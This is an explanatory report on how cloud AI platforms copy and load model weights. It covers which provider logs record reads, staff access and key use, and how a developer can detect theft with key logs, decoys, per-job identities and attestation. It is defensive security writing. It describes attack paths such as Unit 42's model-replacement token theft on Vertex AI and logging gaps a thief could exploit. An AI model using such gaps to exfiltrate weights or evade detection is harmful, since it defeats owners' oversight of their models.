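Step 2 should leave at least 400 entries in the developer's Data Access log, if the log is on. Step 4 should leave none, because the copy isn't in the developer's project. The developer has only the entries from the upload, however many machines later load the model.

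Google's guide doesn't say that the managed bucket is in a tenant project, but Unit 42 found adapter weights in a tenant project during its ModeLeak research. According to The Hacker News (2026), Unit 42 later replaced a victim's model in the roughly 2.5 seconds between when it was uploaded and when Vertex AI read it. Code in the replacement stole a token from the container that gave access to other models in the same tenant project, including one complete set of trained weights. The token also gave access to the tenant project's logs, so the attacker could have read records that the customer normally can't.

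A developer can run the container under its own service account, but the developer's log still won't show the reads. Vertex AI automatically gives that account permission to read the bucket that holds the copy, so anyone who obtains a token for the account may also be able to read the copy.

The developer can avoid the copy by leaving out the `artifactUri` field, which is optional for custom containers, and having the container download the weights from `weights-bucket` each time it starts. The developer's log would then record every load, under an account the developer chose. The developer has to write the download code and, if the download takes a long time, add a setting so that Vertex AI waits for it.

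### How Bedrock copies a model

When a customer imports its own weights into Bedrock, the import job downloads them from the customer's bucket, according to AWS's *(Optional) Protect custom model import jobs using a VPC*. For the 80-billion-parameter model in 32 files, CloudTrail should record at least 32 reads if data events are on. AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models* says that AWS stores and manages the model from then on. By default, AWS encrypts the copy with its own keys, whose use customers can't audit. Using a customer-managed key, which the customer controls through its own policy, leaves some records.

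Customers who fine-tune one of Bedrock's models may not find even a first read of the weights in their audit trail. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* explains that Bedrock reads the training data from the customer's bucket but stores the resulting model in a bucket that AWS controls. The new weights never pass through the customer's storage.

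Companies that sell their models through Bedrock, such as Anthropic, use a different arrangement. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team owns and operates a Model Deployment Account for each of these companies in every region where Bedrock is available. After a company delivers a model, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the company's inference and training software in those accounts. The passage doesn't mention weights, but the model can't run without them. If AWS offered the 2 TB example model in ten regions, there would presumably be at least ten copies, or 4,000 files, outside the developer's control.

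Model providers have no access to these accounts. AWS says this is to protect the privacy of Bedrock's users, since it prevents model providers from reading the prompts people send to their models or the answers the models give. Model providers also can't read Bedrock's logs, so they have no direct way to find out who has accessed their weights.

### What AWS says about access by its staff

AWS says its staff can't sign in to the machines that run the models. In *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, Anthony Liguori, the lead engineer of Bedrock's inference engine, writes that Mantle has no remote login tools and runs only software that AWS has signed and verified. The parts of Mantle that handle model weights also use attestation, in which a security chip measures the software on a machine and signs the result so that another system can check whether the machine is running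 the approved software. According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, every Bedrock model benefits from this design.

The promise has two gaps for a developer worried about its weights. Liguori says staff can't access "customer data", but his examples are prompts and completions. He also describes the machines that run models, not the storage they load the weights from. AWS makes an exception for abuse detection, but *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits it to what users send and receive. For example, staff may review flagged traffic for certain models.

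AWS makes a similar promise about EC2, its service for renting virtual machines. It says that no person or system can log in to the physical servers or read the memory of customers' machines, and that maintenance staff can use only a limited set of logged commands. Developers who run their models on EC2 can also use attestation themselves. In its general statement on staff access, AWS names four more services that its staff have no technical means of accessing, including its key management service, KMS. S3 isn't among them, though the list may not be complete.

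Elsewhere, AWS relies on rules and monitoring. It prohibits its staff from remotely accessing customer data unless the customer asks for it, the law requires it, or AWS has to prevent fraud or abuse. It says it can trace every staff action to the person who took it, and that managers and a separate security team receive regular summaries. Those records stay inside AWS. The statement says customers can use CloudTrail to see work that services do on their behalf and the use of special roles for support staff, which customers can disable. The statement doesn't offer customers a general log of staff access.

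Outside reviews partly fill that gap. AWS gives customers SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor describes a company's security controls and tests whether they worked over a period, often by checking samples. AWS also had NCC Group, a security consultancy, review the design meant to keep AWS staff out of customers' content in EKS, a service for running containers. AWS says the published report explains how NCC Group tested each of its claims about the design.

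### Google's log of staff access

Google offers customers an actual log, called Access Transparency, which records what Google's staff do when they access a customer's content. A customer can turn it on for any project that belongs to an organization. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists five situations in which an access leaves no entry:

1. The law prohibits Google from telling the customer.
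2. The customer gave the Google employee access through its own policy. Cloud Audit Logs record this access instead, if the customer has turned them on.
3. The access doesn't target customer data. Google's example is a query for the average size of records in a database that many customers share.
4. The employee sees only a public identifier or the name of a resource, such as `weights-bucket`.
5. Google's standard automated systems and code make the access.

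The third and fourth exclusions matter little for weights because neither lets anyone read a file. The second moves the record to another log. The first could hide an employee actually reading the weights, for example under a secret court order, and customers can't do much about that.

The fifth covers far more activity than the others. When Vertex AI copies the 400 files or loads them onto a machine, no employee opens anything. Google leaves out such reads because it checks the code first. Its code authorization system verifies that a job comes from code checked into production. Several people must have reviewed that code for security and privacy, and it must have a verified owner. An employee who wrote a private script to copy weights should fail the check.

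Vertex AI has further gaps in its logging. In its guide to Access Transparency for the service, Google Cloud says it doesn't log staff access when customers use custom containers to run models they trained themselves. Dana's deployment works this way, and many developers would probably run their own large language models on Vertex AI the same way. Google Cloud's *Supported services* also warns that access to data in Vertex AI "isn't always logged". It lists Cloud Storage without any such warning, so the original files have better coverage than the copy.

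Here is where different reads of Dana's model should appear:

| Read | Developer's Data Access log | Access Transparency log |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI copies the files from the developer's bucket | Yes, if the log is on | No, because the read is automated |
| A machine loads the copy to run the model | No | No, because the read is automated |
| Malicious code in the container reads the copy | No | No, because the reader isn't a Google employee |
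| A Google engineer opens a file in the developer's bucket | Only if the developer's policy gave the engineer access | Yes, unless one of the exclusions applies |
| A Google engineer opens a file in the copy | No | Apparently not, because Dana uses a custom container |

### Customer Lockbox on Azure

Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets customers decide whether an engineer may look at their data. It requires a paid support plan, and an administrator has to turn it on. According to Microsoft, the process usually starts when a customer reports a problem that the support engineer can't solve with ordinary tools. The engineer requests temporary extra access, and an internal system reviews the request based on its scope and how the engineer signed in. Some requests also need approval from a manager at Microsoft. If the work requires direct access to customer data, the customer receives an email and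 has four days to approve or deny the request. If the customer doesn't respond, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.

The activity log records when someone creates, approves or denies a request. From it, the customer can learn that an engineer had permission for a certain period, but not which of the 400 files the engineer opened.

Lockbox doesn't cover every service. In June 2025 Microsoft's list included Azure Storage and virtual machines but not Azure Machine Learning, which a developer might use to run its model. In April 2026 Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, found that most key services were on the list.

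Microsoft also doesn't ask for approval in emergencies, such as a major outage or a security incident, or when an engineer comes across customer data by accident. Its example is a network engineer who records traffic while looking for a fault. Legal demands for data don't go through Lockbox either. Lockbox applies to engineers, so customers can't use it to approve or reject routine reads by Microsoft's automated services.

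Microsoft Cloud for Sovereignty, a product for customers with strict rules about who controls their data, adds transparency logs, which are closer to Google's log. They show when engineers used temporary access to reach a customer's resources. Microsoft says the logs help customers understand what data an engineer could have seen, which is less specific than a list of the files the engineer read.

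### Anthropic's weights in its partners' clouds

These gaps affect the most valuable files of companies that sell models through several clouds. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's Claude models in many regions, and infers that the weights are in a large number of ordinary data centers. Its author thinks it "quite unlikely" that Anthropic has direct access to tamper-proof access logs there. This is an outsider's guess. Anthropic may have negotiated better terms than the public documentation offers, which outsiders can't easily check.

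The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to document how its models would meet the ASL-3 security standard even in a partner's environment, such as a cloud, where safeguards differed. It did not require access to the partner's logs. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so this requirement may no longer apply.

In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding description of the safeguards it intended to use for ASL-3. Staff would get only temporary access to weights, after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. The company would collect its main security logs in one system and use people and automated checks to watch for access to the weights. Anthropic didn't say whether those logs would include any from a cloud provider. Without the provider's logs, the system couldn't detect a read inside a Model Deployment Account.

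### Whether reviewed code and audits are enough

Google's defense of its fifth exclusion is reasonable within limits. Automated systems constantly have to handle customers' data, and a log of all their actions would be enormous and mostly useless to customers. Code review makes it hard for one employee to misuse those systems secretly. An outside auditor can also examine internal records that a provider couldn't show to one customer without exposing other customers.

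A developer investigating a theft needs to know who read a specific file at a specific time, such as `model-00217-of-00400` at 2:14 on November 3. An audit can establish that a provider restricted access to its storage during the year and that the requests in the auditor's sample had proper approval, but not who made that read. If the read wasn't in the sample, the auditor may never have looked at it.

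Code review is also a weak defense against the confused deputy problem. The Serverless Application Repository and AppSync were running AWS's own production code when researchers got them to act for the wrong customer. A Google service with a similar flaw could pass code authorization, which verifies where the code came from but not whether someone is misusing the service. Access Transparency would then omit the read as routine automated access. The developer's own log would also have no entry if the files were stolen from the provider's copy.

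Customers sometimes get a more specific answer than they would find in an audit report. For example, AWS searched its own logs for misuse of the AppSync flaw, though customers had to trust AWS's report of what it found.

More detailed logs would help customers when the provider is honest but one of its services has been tricked. The provider could give each customer a list of the reads of that customer's copy, including the endpoint or job that caused each one, without releasing records of all its automated work. Until a provider offers that, a developer could try to negotiate a contract that requires the provider to search its internal logs after a suspected theft and hand over the relevant entries.

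## Encryption-key records and the detection of unusual reads

A developer that never turned on logging of file reads may still have a record of many of them if it encrypted the weights with a customer-managed key. The storage system can't decrypt a file without the key service that holds this key, and its requests to that service create separate log entries.

### How the read at 2:14 uses the key

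S3 encrypts every new file, but by default it uses its own keys, whose use doesn't appear in the customer's log. If the developer chooses a customer-managed key in KMS, S3 uses two keys for each file, as AWS explains. A data key encrypts the file. KMS then encrypts, or wraps, the data key under the developer's key, and S3 stores the wrapped data key with the file. SageMaker's read of `model-00217-of-00400` goes like this:

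1. SageMaker requests the file from S3 under the role `weights-loader`.
2. S3 sends the wrapped data key to KMS in a `Decrypt` request.
3. KMS checks that the role may use the developer's key, unwraps the data key and returns it.
4. S3 decrypts the file, removes the data key from memory and sends SageMaker the plain weights.

CloudTrail records the `Decrypt` request. Shortened and with invented values, the entry should look something like this:

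```
"eventSource": "kms.amazonaws.com",
"eventName": "Decrypt",
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/weights-loader/SageMaker"
},
"requestParameters": {
  "encryptionContext": {
    "aws:s3:arn": "arn:aws:s3:::weights-bucket/model-00217-of-00400"
  }
}
```

The encryption context is a label that S3 attaches when it encrypts a file and must supply again to decrypt the file. According to AWS's *Encryption context*, the label is cryptographically bound to the encrypted data, so decryption fails if the label differs. The file name in the entry is good evidence because KMS would not have unwrapped the key if S3 had named a different file. The developer can also add its own label at upload, such as the model's name, to make all 400 files easy to find in the log. The developer shouldn't put secrets in the label, because the log shows it in plain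 text.

The entry may not name SageMaker as the calling service, because S3 sent the request to KMS. An investigator can trace the role to SageMaker through the `AssumeRole` event.

### A log that is on by default

CloudTrail treats requests to KMS as management events, so it keeps them in the free 90-day event history. AWS's *Logging management events* says customers can't exclude KMS events from that history. A developer that discovers a theft within 90 days can therefore search for `Decrypt` entries even if it never paid for data events.

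Anyone who wants to keep the entries for longer needs a trail, but some trail settings leave out key use. According to AWS's guide to management events, requests to encrypt, decrypt and generate data keys make up more than 99% of KMS events. The guide explains how to filter them out by logging only "Write" events, in which case the trail still records a key's deletion but not its use. A trail can also exclude KMS altogether, and AWS warns that events missed during the exclusion can't be recovered. Changing the setting produces a `PutEventSelectors` event, even if an intruder does it to hide their activity.

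When a caller in another account uses the developer's key, both accounts get a log entry. So if Bedrock has to use that key to open its copy of an imported model in a provider-owned account, the developer's log should show the key's use, even though the developer can't see the read itself. But if KMS refuses a request from another account, only the caller's log has an entry. S3, by contrast, shows refused requests to the bucket's owner, so the KMS and S3 logs together record more than either alone.

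Encrypting the weights under a KMS key also prevents one of the simpler thefts, in which an intruder makes the bucket public and downloads the weights anonymously. S3 accepts requests for files encrypted this way only if they carry a valid signature.

### Grants to services

A service often needs the key for a job that runs after the engineer has logged off. It can get this access through a grant, a permission attached to one key for one grantee. According to AWS, the service typically creates the grant on behalf of a user, uses it and deletes it when the task is done. Grants can allow access but not deny it. They aren't part of the key's policy, so an administrator who reads only the policy will miss them. The right to create grants also deserves care, because someone who gets it from a policy can give others access to the key without having that access themselves.

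A grant can depend on the encryption context. In AWS's example, a grant to the database service RDS works only when the context contains `"aws:rds:db-id": "db-1234"`. RDS can't use that grant to open any other database, even one belonging to the same customer, whatever instructions it receives.

Each of the example model's 400 files has its own name in its encryption context, so a grant that required an exact match would cover only one file. AWS's *GrantConstraints* describes a looser test, `EncryptionContextSubset`, which requires certain labels and ignores any others. If the developer adds `"model": "example-1t"` to every file's encryption context at upload, a single grant that requires this label covers the 400 files and nothing else under the key.

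AWS's *Document history* dates grants to service principals to March 6, 2026. Before then, customers could make grants only to identities such as roles. A grant to a service principal must name the resource the service is working for, as a source condition on a bucket does. The bucket condition is optional and customers often leave it out, but KMS rejects these grants if the resource is missing. The resource's ARN must include an account number, so the grant always shows whose resource it is. The sample log entry for such a grant in AWS's *CreateGrant* names Alice, the user who created it, and gives her network address. For a read under a service principal, that entry may be the closest the key log comes to identifying a person.

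### S3 Bucket Keys

By default, S3 contacts KMS for every request for an encrypted file. One load of the model produces 400 `Decrypt` events if the program reads whole files, and 31,600 if it reads them in 64 MB pieces. AWS charges for these requests and offers S3 Bucket Keys to reduce the bill. With Bucket Keys enabled, KMS issues one key for the bucket, which S3 keeps for a limited time and uses to handle the files' data keys without contacting KMS again.

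AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* says that bucket keys can cut the cost of KMS requests by up to 99%. They also make the KMS log much worse as evidence, because it has far fewer entries and the encryption context in each contains the bucket's ARN instead of the file's. The entries therefore no longer show which file anyone read.

S3 fetches the bucket's key at least once for each requester, so that the key log shows the requester had access. But AWS later let sessions of the same role share a key if their permissions match. Suppose SageMaker loads the model at 2:14 under `weights-loader`, and at 2:20 a thief uses stolen credentials for that role to make 400 reads. If S3 still has the bucket's key, those reads may add no events to the key log.

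S3 also doesn't check the key's policy again while it holds the bucket's key. If an administrator withdraws a role's access to the key in an emergency, the role's reads may continue for a while, so it is safer to deny the role in the bucket's policy as well.

Bucket Keys suit buckets with millions of small files. For a bucket with 400 files worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the developer should probably leave Bucket Keys off and pay for the extra requests. A developer that turns Bucket Keys off later has to copy the existing files to change how S3 encrypts them.

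### Keys outside AWS

A customer-managed key in KMS is still stored on AWS's machines. With an external key store, which AWS introduced in November 2022, the customer keeps the key on its own system. KMS sends each request to a proxy, a program the customer runs that forwards requests to the customer's key manager. These requests carry only data keys, not the 2 TB of weights.

AWS's *External key stores* explains that KMS encrypts the data with its own key material and the customer's system then encrypts the result again, so neither party can decrypt it alone. If the customer disconnects the proxy, AWS can't decrypt any more data keys. Services that have already cached a data key can keep using it until the cache expires or the customer deactivates the resource.

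The proxy can keep a log that nobody at AWS can edit. According to AWS's *Control access to your external key store*, each request includes the caller's ARN, the KMS key, the operation and any AWS service the caller went through. The developer could use these fields to write a rule that allows `weights-loader` to decrypt only through S3, and only while a deployment is in progress. The fields don't include a file name, though, and the proxy relies on AWS for the caller's identity. The log is therefore independent evidence that AWS requested a key at 2:14, but not of who the caller was.

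AWS doesn't recommend external key stores to most customers. The customer pays for the equipment and is responsible if it fails, and if the external key is lost, so is everything encrypted under it. AWS advises a round trip of 35 milliseconds or less between its data center and the key manager. At 35 milliseconds each, unwrapping 400 data keys one after another adds 14 seconds to loading the model, which is tolerable. An outage is worse, because new servers can't load the model until the proxy is working again.

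### Google's reasons for using a key

Google Cloud also supports keys in an external key manager. For some customers it adds Key Access Justifications, a feature that attaches a reason code to each request to use a key. These are the main codes in Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes*:

| Reason code | When Google uses it | Does it cover automated access? |
|---|---|---|
| `CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS` | The customer's account accesses data, or a system does so indirectly on its behalf | Yes |
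| `GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION` | Google's systems index, cache or back up data, or carry out managed operations | Yes |
| `CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING` | A technical fault prevents a more precise code, or a service doesn't support the feature | Yes, along with some staff access |
| `REASON_NOT_EXPECTED` | A service involved in the request isn't fully integrated with the feature | Possibly |
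| `CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT` | The customer has opened a support case | Mainly staff |
| `GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE` | Staff debug or repair a system | No |
| `GOOGLE_RESPONSE_TO_PRODUCTION_ALERT` | Staff investigate a suspected outage | No |
| `GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW` | Google checks for security problems, fraud or abuse | Not specified |
| `THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST` | Google responds to a legal request | Not specified |

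To refuse requests, the customer lists the codes it will accept:

```
"keyAccessJustificationsPolicy": {
  "allowedAccessReasons": [
    "CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS",
    "GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION"
  ]
}
```

With this policy, a Google engineer who needs the key to repair a system can't decrypt the weights. In principle the policy also blocks requests that result from a court order, which Access Transparency may leave out of its log. Refusing either of the two codes in the list makes the service unavailable, according to Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications*.

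So a customer can refuse access to Google's staff but not to its automated services, and a tricked service would most likely send the same code as one working properly. Google also recommends accepting `CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING` to avoid an outage when the more precise codes fail. A developer that follows this advice allows some staff access under that code.

Two further codes are useful to a developer as alarms. They are the codes for customer access and system operations with the prefix `MODIFIED_`. Google sends them if, in the past seven days, one of its administrators has reset the organization's root account or Google has made an emergency access to a resource in the same project or folder.

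An external key manager receives the reason for a request before the key is used, and products from Fortanix and Thales can refuse the request automatically. Google's audit log records the reason only afterward.

According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, the feature works only within Assured Workloads, Google's product for customers with regulatory requirements, and the customer's choice of package determines which parts are available. Google Cloud's *Configure Key Access Justifications with Cloud KMS and Cloud HSM* states that policies on keys stored at Google are available only with the package for Japan, but the overview suggests a somewhat wider choice.

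### The service still receives the weights

Google says its justifications control only the step from data at rest to data in use. Every key described so far has the same limit, so a tricked service still receives readable weights, and so does malicious code running inside it.

The key log records the same identity as the storage log. It can confirm that `weights-loader` read file 217 at 2:14, which helps if the storage log is missing or someone has tampered with it, but it can't show which endpoint needed the file or who initiated the request. To detect a theft, the developer has to notice something unusual about the reads themselves.

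### One theft among 20,000 reads

Suppose the developer's systems load the model 50 times a day for new servers, evaluations and further training. If each load reads 400 whole files, that makes 20,000 reads a day. A thief who copies the model once adds 400 more, or 2%.

An alarm based on volume is unlikely to catch this. If the loads are independent, their daily number will typically vary by about 7 in either direction (the square root of 50), and a single theft looks like one extra load. To avoid constant false alarms, the developer might set the threshold at three times the usual variation above the average, or 71 loads. On an average day, a thief could then take 20 complete copies without reaching it. A thief could also copy ten files a day for 40 days, which adds 0.05% to the daily count.

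Matching reads to known jobs works better. The developer keeps a list of its jobs, with the role, start time and number of machines for each, and a program tries to assign every read to a job. Each machine should read each file once, shortly after it starts. Any read that doesn't fit needs an explanation, so the thief's 400 reads stand out as clearly among 2 million reads as among 20,000, and even ten stray reads a day would show up.

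The list of jobs is hard to keep complete. Cloud services replace failed machines and add new ones when traffic rises, often without an event that the customer can see. If one load in 50 has no visible event, the developer gets 400 unexplained reads every day that look exactly like a theft. Somebody has to investigate them, and after a month of harmless explanations that person may stop looking closely. Matching also fails if the thief has a job on the list. An intruder who starts a deployment with an engineer's stolen password creates a job that matches the reads, and malicious code that copies the weights from a machine's memory adds no reads.

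A decoy is a file that looks valuable but that no job has a reason to open. The developer could add a folder of random-number files called `release-candidate/` to the bucket. The normal number of reads is zero, so one read is enough for an alarm. The folder has to be separate from the real weights because SageMaker downloads everything under the prefix it receives, so a decoy in the same folder would set off the alarm at every deployment.

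Backup services and malware scanners also open everything they find, so their routine reads of the decoy would set off the alarm. The developer can prevent this by leaving the decoy out of its own backup plan and scans, so that any read by either service is unexpected and still triggers the alarm. This is better than making the alarm ignore both services, because a stranger who tricked the backup service into copying the whole bucket would then go unnoticed.

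On AWS, the developer can encrypt the decoy under a key that it uses for nothing else. Any successful `Decrypt` event for that key means someone has opened the decoy, and these events appear in the event history even if data events are off. The decoy will not detect a thief who knows which 400 files to take, or malicious code that runs inside a legitimate job and reads only the files that job already reads.

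| Method | A normal day | A day with one theft | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume alarm | About 20,000 reads, often 3,000 more or fewer | 400 more reads | Single thefts, and slow ones almost entirely |
| Matching reads to jobs | No unexplained reads, if the list of jobs is complete | 400 unexplained reads | Theft through a job on the list, or from a machine's memory |
| Decoy file | No reads | At least one read, if the thief opens the decoy | A thief who takes only the real files |

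The three methods cost little compared with the model, and a developer can use all of them. The volume alarm is still worth having to catch a thief who copies the weights quickly, especially if it counts bytes rather than requests, since the number of requests depends on how a program divides the files.

### A separate identity for each job

Theft is easier to detect when fewer jobs share an identity. If the 50 daily loads run under 50 different identities, each identity makes 400 reads a day. A thief who copies the model with one of them doubles its count, which even a simple volume alarm can catch. Under a single shared identity, the same theft would add only 2%.

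On Google Cloud, this means replacing the default service agent with a service account that the developer creates, as Google has advised since the 2026 findings on Vertex AI. For a training job, an administrator could:

1. Create an account for the job, such as `train-run-5521`.
2. Give the account permission to read the folder it needs in `weights-bucket`, and nothing else.
3. Give the engineer who submits the job permission to act as this account, but no other.
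4. Disable the account when the job ends.

If each job has its own account, its reads appear in the log under the job's name. A token stolen from the job's machine can't open other teams' files, and any read by `train-run-5521` after the job has ended is suspicious. Creating these accounts by hand is tedious, so a developer that runs 50 jobs a day would have to automate it. The program that creates the accounts then becomes a target too, because it can give anyone access to the weights.

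Some reads, such as those Vertex AI makes when an engineer registers a model, still use the identities of Google's agents. Keeping the weights in a separate project limits the damage, because the developer then has a short list of outside identities that it deliberately admitted. If the encryption key is in a third project with different administrators, no single administrator can give a new identity access to the weights.

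A developer on AWS can create a role for each job, which also restores some of the detail that Bucket Keys remove from the key log. S3 fetches the bucket's key separately for each role, so the log should contain at least one entry for every job that read the weights.

### Weights that only approved software can decrypt

Separate identities don't help if the wrong program gets hold of the right one. Attestation addresses this by making access to the key depend on the software that a machine is running. AWS (2025) introduced it for ordinary EC2 machines in September 2025, with support in KMS. A developer could use it for the weights as follows:

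1. It builds a machine image that contains the software for running the model. AWS's tools calculate a measurement, a short code that depends on everything in the image.
2. It encrypts the 400 files before uploading them, with a data key wrapped by KMS.
3. It writes a key policy that allows decryption only for machines with that measurement.
4. When a machine starts, a security component called NitroTPM produces a signed document with the machine's measurement and a public key.
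5. The machine sends KMS this document with its `Decrypt` request. KMS checks it and returns the data key in a form that only that machine can open, as AWS describes.

The encryption in step 2 has to happen before the upload. If S3 encrypts the weights, it also decrypts them for any identity with the right permissions. With the weights already encrypted, a tricked backup service or a thief with a stolen role can still download all 400 files but can't read them.

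According to AWS's *Monitoring attested requests*, the log entry for an attested request includes information from the signed document. The developer can use this to check which approved image opened the weights, which a log of identities alone would not show.

The measurement describes the machine as it started. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* notes that changes made after launch affect the measurement only if they survive a restart, so an attacker who breaks into a running machine may keep access to the weights in its memory. Developers can reduce this risk by building images that nobody can log in to, including their own administrators. Someone who can edit the key's policy could still add the measurement of an image that leaks the weights, so permission to edit the policy needs as much protection as the weights.

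Attestation on AWS also relies on AWS, which makes the security component and runs KMS. AWS promises that its staff can't get into customers' EC2 machines, including those with GPUs or AWS's own Trainium and Inferentia chips, according to an AWS blog post quoted by AWSInsider (2024). The developer can use attestation to verify its own software, but not to verify that promise independently.

### Cost and availability for AI chips

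Large models need GPUs or similar accelerators, which the main forms of confidential computing didn't cover for years. AWS's older product, Nitro Enclaves, isolates a program from the rest of a machine and gives it no network connection of its own. *AWS re:Invent 2025* summarizes a conference talk in which two product managers said that instance attestation brings similar protection to machines with GPUs and AI accelerators. Another summary of the talk says it runs nearly as fast as a machine without a virtualization layer and is available in all AWS commercial and US government regions.

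The greater burden is the engineering work. Every software update produces a new measurement, which the developer has to add to the key's policy before the new machines can load the model, and the old measurement has to be removed afterward. The developer also loses some of the convenience of managed services, because SageMaker's ordinary download would deliver files that its machines can't decrypt. The developer would presumably have to run its own fleet on EC2.

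On Google Cloud, an external key manager can provide part of the same control. Thales' *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies* describes settings that restrict a key to chosen workloads on Confidential VMs, Google's machines with encrypted memory. By the end of 2025, Google and Microsoft both offered such machines with Nvidia's H100 chip, but with only one chip per machine. The H100 has at most 94 GB of memory in these machines, so the 2 TB example model would need at least 22 machines, and the encrypted connections between them would slow the model down.
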